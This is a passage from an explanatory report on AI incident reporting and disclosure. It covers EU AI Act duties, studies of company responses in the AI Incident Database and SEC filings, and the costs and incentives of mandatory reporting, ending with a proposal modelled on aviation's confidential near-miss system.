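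No reporting deadline starts to run until someone connects the harm with the system. Even then, it may be unclear whether the harm is serious enough to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns that authorities may find it hard to apply the word "serious" consistently.

Customers often lack the evidence to make that connection. Article 26 requires them to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. A hospital may have its patients' risk scores while the developer has the model's version history and error messages. Customers should therefore have the contract guarantee them access to the developer's logs.

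Reports that do reach an authority may not help other customers. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires reports to authorities, not to the public. California plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

### What companies disclose

Of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues examined, 57.5% involved some form of recall, suspension or removal, though mostly after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. They found no evidence of formal reporting in 82.9% of the cases to which they applied Article 73. This figure is weak evidence about compliance, because most of the incidents happened before the reporting duty existed, and reports to authorities would rarely appear in the news stories they searched.

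Companies publish much less about what they have learned. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of these reports were official statements that a developer or customer had volunteered. The rest were reactions from victims, legislators and others, or comments companies had given to journalists or regulators. In some of these comments, companies shifted the blame. After criticism of Epic's sepsis model, for example, a spokesperson pointed out that hospitals could adapt it to their own practice.

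In their official statements, companies said they intended to improve but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently. A response also didn't seem more likely when it was obvious which organisation was responsible. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and deployed the system made up about 45% of the database, but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response.

The count is a poor measure of how often companies respond. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, and when a company compensates its victims privately, there is no public record for the editors to tag or for other developers to learn from.

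Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish filings that describe risks a reasonable investor would consider important. In a November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and 9,001 incidents from three databases. They sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings before and after the event.

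| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after the incident | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

Even the figure of 50% of incidents with some disclosure is generous, because a general warning about AI errors could count as a match. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. When they disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident, the relevant passage usually stayed the same or changed only in general terms.

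Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security faults, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies were more likely to have disclosed a risk beforehand if they had only developed the system (58%) than if they had only deployed it (24%). A hospital group or retailer may not think of faults in a system it bought as its own risk.

Disclosure is becoming more common. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that never appeared in the filings, but that share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. AI models did most of the classification, but they agreed closely with human coders on samples. The study leaves out companies not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

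A missing disclosure doesn't necessarily break the law. One warehouse worker's injury, for example, may matter too little to Amazon's finances for investors to need to know about it. The study therefore mainly shows that rules written for investors are a poor substitute for incident reports, because serious harm to a person can have little effect on a company's share price.

### Should companies have to report incidents?

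Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that companies won't publish damaging facts voluntarily and that an authority can see patterns that no single customer can. Some evidence also suggests that publicity changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But a mine injury is much easier to recognise and count than a biased credit decision.

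Critics object to the work that reporting requires. If a report takes 40 hours and a medical software company has to file 50 a year, that is 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. A large company could easily absorb that, but a start-up with five employees would lose a fifth of its staff time. Authorities also need enough people to read the reports, or they will miss the serious ones among the trivial ones.

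Compulsory disclosure can also become routine. Cybersecurity research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' risk warnings were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to publish such warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed.

A duty to report may discourage companies from looking for faults. Suppose two developers each sell a system that causes 20 serious incidents a year. One monitors carefully, finds 16 and reports them all, while the other barely looks and reports four. The careful developer's system seems four times as dangerous, and the developer faces more questions from regulators, customers and lawyers. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to monitor their systems as well as report incidents. But an authority can check that a monitoring plan exists much more easily than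 it can check how hard a developer looks for incidents.

American aviation has a way to reduce this problem. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report near misses and mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar division would suit AI. Companies would have to report deaths and serious injuries, and their reports of near misses would be protected. The protection should cover only the act of reporting. The retailer could then report its leak without being fined for having found it, but would still have to tell the 3,000 neighbours.
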